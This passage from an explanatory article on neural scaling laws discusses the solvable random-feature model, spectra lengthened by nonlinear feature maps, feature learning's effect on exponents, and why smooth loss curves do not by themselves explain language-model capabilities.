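The formula does not include the number of latent features. Under this theory, the power law would end when n* reaches the longest context the model can read, or when correlations in the text stop following a power law. The theory also assumes that models quickly learn to use the words within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for methods with fixed features, and they consider theories based on such methods, which include the solvable model, a limited guide to language models. Their own theory covers only the case where data is the limiting resource, and they tested it on two fairly small collections of text.

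Barkeshli and colleagues went further and removed the power laws from the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link at random. Almost all points have a similar number of links, and neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next point in a walk.

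The transformers' loss above the entropy still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For data, the squared error of the power-law fit was about 1/24 that of an exponential fit. The solvable model has no power law when the spectrum is flat, so Maloney, Roberts and Sully's conclusion that scaling needs a power-law spectrum does not extend to transformers trained this way.

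The walks also have clearly finite structure, since a learner needs only a table of probabilities for the next step. Estimating that table by counting steps in the training data gives a loss whose excess over the entropy falls as 1/T, the same rate as in the solvable model beyond M. A power law in the loss can therefore occur even when there is a limited amount to learn from the data, and observing one in language models does not establish that their M is still far away.

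## How nonlinear feature maps lengthen the power law

The solvable model starts from a latent space larger than N and T, which stands in for the effect of a real network's nonlinear functions. Maloney, Roberts and Sully based this shortcut on the spectra they computed for two real datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so its input dimension N_in is 3,072. For WikiText, they used the embedding of the language model GPT-2, which turns each token into 768 numbers.

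### Where measured spectra stop

In both datasets the eigenvalues follow an approximate power law from about the tenth rank, then drop steeply towards zero. The drop comes near rank T when there are fewer examples than input values, because T examples can vary in at most T directions, and near rank N_in when there are more. When Maloney, Roberts and Sully kept only some of the pixels, or only some of the 768 numbers, the power law became shorter.

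CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but each image has only 3,072 input values. When a linear model is trained directly on the pixels, the roughly 47,000 images beyond the first 3,072 can only refine its 3,072 coefficients.

The power law is only approximate. The blog post *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* compares the number of eigenvalues of each size in a dataset's spectrum with the number expected from a power law. Raw CIFAR-10 images fit poorly. After a random nonlinear map to 10,000 features, they fit well, with α at about 0.22 and small deviations among the smallest eigenvalues. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fits poorly even after the map. An approximate power law is enough for the solvable model's argument, but this comparison suggests that nonlinear maps can make the spectrum fit a power law more closely as well as lengthen the power law.

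The text spectrum has a different limitation. Each example is a single token, so the spectrum depends on how often tokens occur and how GPT-2 represents them, but not on their order.

### Linear and ReLU maps

Maloney, Roberts and Sully mapped 15,000 CIFAR-10 images to a larger number of features, N. A random linear map, in which each feature is a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values, added only zero eigenvalues. They then applied a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each weighted sum. The power law continued past rank 3,072 and grew longer as N increased, until the number of images limited it.

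Suppose a dataset has two inputs and four examples, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and we add the sum of the inputs as a third feature. The covariance matrix of the three features has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, so the sum adds no new direction. If we apply a ReLU to all three features, the eigenvalues become 0.93, 0.25 and 0.07, so the features now vary in three directions.

The new direction can also be useful. Adding the ReLU features of the two inputs and subtracting the ReLU feature of their sum gives 1 when the inputs have opposite signs and 0 when they have the same sign, which no weighted sum of the original inputs can do.

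### Why α falls

The ReLU lengthens the power law, but it also makes the eigenvalues fall slightly more slowly with rank. This lowers α, so the loss also falls more slowly as N and T grow. Maloney, Roberts and Sully saw this in CIFAR-10, MNIST and their own artificial data, and left its origin as an open question.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) offer a likely answer in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*. They replaced the ReLU with polynomials and assumed Gaussian inputs. Squaring a weighted sum of inputs produces products of pairs of inputs. The variance of a product of two independent inputs is the product of their variances, so if the largest variance is 1, the product of the inputs ranked r and s has variance 1/(r × s)^(1+α).

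We can count how many products are large. Only 100 of the original inputs have a variance of at least 1/100^(1+α), but 236 products of two different inputs do. If we replace 100 with 10,000, there are 46,784 such products, or 4.7 for each original input. The surplus grows only with the logarithm of the rank. For a polynomial of degree p, Paquette and colleagues proved that the eigenvalue of rank j is of the order

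(log^(p−1)(j+1) / j)^(1+α)

for almost all ranks up to N. The exponent is therefore the same as for the inputs, but the logarithm makes the spectrum look flatter over any limited range. In one example the inputs had α = 0.31, and quadratic and cubic maps lowered the fitted value to between 0.06 and 0.17. The proof does not cover the ReLU. If the ReLU behaves similarly, as their simulations suggest, the fall in α is an effect of limited size that fades very slowly.

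The theorem also indicates that a polynomial of degree p needs only slightly more than N^(1/p) inputs to extend the power law across N features. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, for example, form about 4.7 million different pairs. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) analysed regression on polynomial features of power-law inputs. They found that the number of examples a learner needs depends on the effective dimension of the inputs, which accounts for their unequal variances, rather than on the number of inputs.

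### Do better architectures preserve the power law?

Maloney, Roberts and Sully conjecture, but did not test, that better network architectures better preserve the power law of their inputs. Paquette and colleagues have since measured the CIFAR-10 spectrum after each layer of three kinds of network: a plain multilayer network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), which detects the same local patterns all over an image, and ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. The table gives the lowest fitted value of 1+α in any layer, over ranks 11 to 200. The raw images have a value of 1.35.

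| Network | Before training | After training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.95 | 0.89 | 58% |
| CNN | 1.05 | 0.56 | 87% |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 84% |

Before training, the measurements are consistent with the conjecture, because the MLP flattens the spectrum most and is the least accurate once trained. After training, the two accurate networks instead have much flatter spectra in their intermediate layers than the MLP, although the last layer's spectrum is steeper than that of the raw images in all three. A good network evidently does more than preserve the power law. These measurements test the conjecture only indirectly, because Paquette and colleagues measured the outputs of layers, whereas the features that correspond to a network's parameters are those of the neural tangent kernel.

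### A longer spectrum without a lower loss

Maloney, Roberts and Sully also checked whether a longer spectrum leads to a longer power law in the loss. They drew latent features as before, mixed them linearly into fewer inputs and passed these through a wide random ReLU layer. The label still depended on all the latent features. When they mixed 20,000 latent features into 784 inputs, the spectrum after the ReLU layer extended past rank 784. The same happened with MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each.

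In simulations with 10,000 latent features, α = 1.5 and 5,000 ReLU features, the loss stopped falling once the number of examples exceeded the number of inputs, so it did not follow the spectrum.

They then compared the artificial data with a real task, distinguishing sevens from nines in MNIST. Inputs in both datasets had 784 dimensions and went through 20,000 random ReLU features. They chose α = 0.4 for the artificial data so that the two losses would fall at the same rate at first. The loss on the artificial data levelled off at about 784 examples. On MNIST it kept falling as a power law until all of the roughly 12,000 images were in use, more than 15 times the input dimension.

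The artificial inputs lack information needed to predict the label. Mixing 20,000 latent features into 784 inputs discards most of the latent directions, and Maloney, Roberts and Sully point out that there is no reason to expect random nonlinear features to line up with the lost ones. Even well-chosen nonlinear features would not help with this data. The latent features are Gaussian, and both the inputs and the label are weighted sums of them, so the best possible prediction of the label is a weighted sum of the inputs. The rest of the label is statistically independent of the inputs. The lowest loss any learner can reach is therefore the solvable model's plateau for N = N_in.

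The pixels of a handwritten digit nearly always contain enough information to tell a seven from a nine. Which digit it is depends on how the pixels combine, for example on whether the strokes at the top close into a loop. Nonlinear features can capture such combinations, just as the ReLU features in the small example captured whether two inputs had opposite signs.

A longer spectrum thus keeps the loss falling only if the label also depends on the added directions in a way that can be learned from the inputs. The solvable model assumes this condition and does not explain it, because the learner's features draw directly on all M latent features. The MNIST result shows that the condition can hold in real data, but that result comes from a single two-class task.

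Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a way to account for the labels. They studied kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a fixed and often infinite set of nonlinear features. They approximated the independent directions of these features with Hermite polynomials, which are polynomials of the inputs chosen to be uncorrelated when the inputs are Gaussian. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a product of input variances times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree.

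They then measured how much of the label lies along each polynomial. From these measurements and the covariance matrix of the images, they could predict how the test loss falls with dataset size on real image collections, including ImageNet. In the artificial data above, the predictable part of the label lies entirely along polynomials of degree one, so the higher degrees lengthen the spectrum without lowering the loss. The method measures the structure of the labels rather than deriving it, so it doesn't explain why natural labels depend on so many nonlinear directions.

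### Learned features

The features in these experiments are fixed, and Maloney, Roberts and Sully think scaling laws probably do not require learned features. To study the effect of feature learning, they propose adding a small quadratic term in the parameters to the learner's prediction. They think this might break the symmetry between N and T and produce unequal exponents, but they leave the calculation to future work.

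In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) solved a different model, in which the features start random and then change at an adjustable speed. They found that the effect of this change depends on how difficult the task is for the initial features. Suppose the spectrum falls as 1/k^(1+α), and the part of the label's variance outside the k largest directions falls as k^(−(1+α)β). They call a task hard if β is below 1 and easy if it is above 1.

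With fixed features, the loss falls with the number of training steps t as t^(−β). On easy tasks, feature learning lowers the loss but leaves the exponent unchanged. On hard tasks, it raises the exponent to 2β/(1+β), nearly twice β when β is small. On these tasks, the features grow stronger during training, so the model learns the weak directions sooner.

By this definition, the task in the solvable model is always hard. The weights of all latent features in its labels have the same typical size, so the variance outside the k largest directions falls as k^(−α). This makes β equal to α/(1+α). For α = 1, β is 0.5, and feature learning would raise the exponent for training time from 0.5 to 0.67. With the best split of a compute budget C, the loss would fall as C^(−0.4) instead of C^(−0.33).

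In Bordelon and colleagues' model, feature learning does not change the exponent for model size. It brings the learner to the plateau sooner without lowering it, partly because they allow the features to grow or shrink in strength but not to leave the space spanned by the initial N features.

They tested the predicted exponents for training time on convolutional networks, using enlarged versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, β was 0.30, and the loss fell at close to the predicted exponent of 0.46. For CIFAR-10, β was 0.075 and the predicted exponent was 0.14. The loss followed this prediction at first but later fell faster. They suggest exploring whether this happened because real networks learn features outside the initial space.

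*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from language models. The researchers trained Llama 2 models of several sizes to predict short stories and the pixels of images, and measured which part of the neural tangent kernel's spectrum drove the fall in loss at each stage of training. Learning began in the directions with large eigenvalues and moved towards those with small ones. This movement stopped at some point in the smaller models and went further in the larger ones.

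To isolate the effect of learned features, Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer and froze the rest. Learning reached smaller eigenvalues when the frozen layers came from a trained model than when they were random, for every model size and on both datasets. This fits the view that larger models do better because they use more directions, but it also suggests that learned features help a model use the weak ones. They say that establishing the mechanism would require controlled interventions.

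### Loss and capabilities

Feature learning could affect what a model can do even if it had no effect on the exponents. In the solvable model, random features and a power-law spectrum are enough to produce the power law in the loss. A learner trained on artificial data with the same spectrum as natural text, but without grammar, facts or arguments, would show the same smooth fall in loss and gain no skill except predicting that data. The transformers that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on random walks come close to this case. Their loss fell as a power law, although they had little to learn beyond a table of links.

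A smooth loss curve is therefore not enough to explain why language models learn to translate or write programs. The explanation must involve structure that the covariance does not capture, such as how words combine into sentences and sentences into arguments.

The loss is still relevant to capabilities because the training text includes translations and programs, which a model can predict better as it gets better at translating and programming. But we can't tell from the size of a fall in loss which skills a model has gained, and the loss could stop following a power law without capabilities levelling off at the same point.
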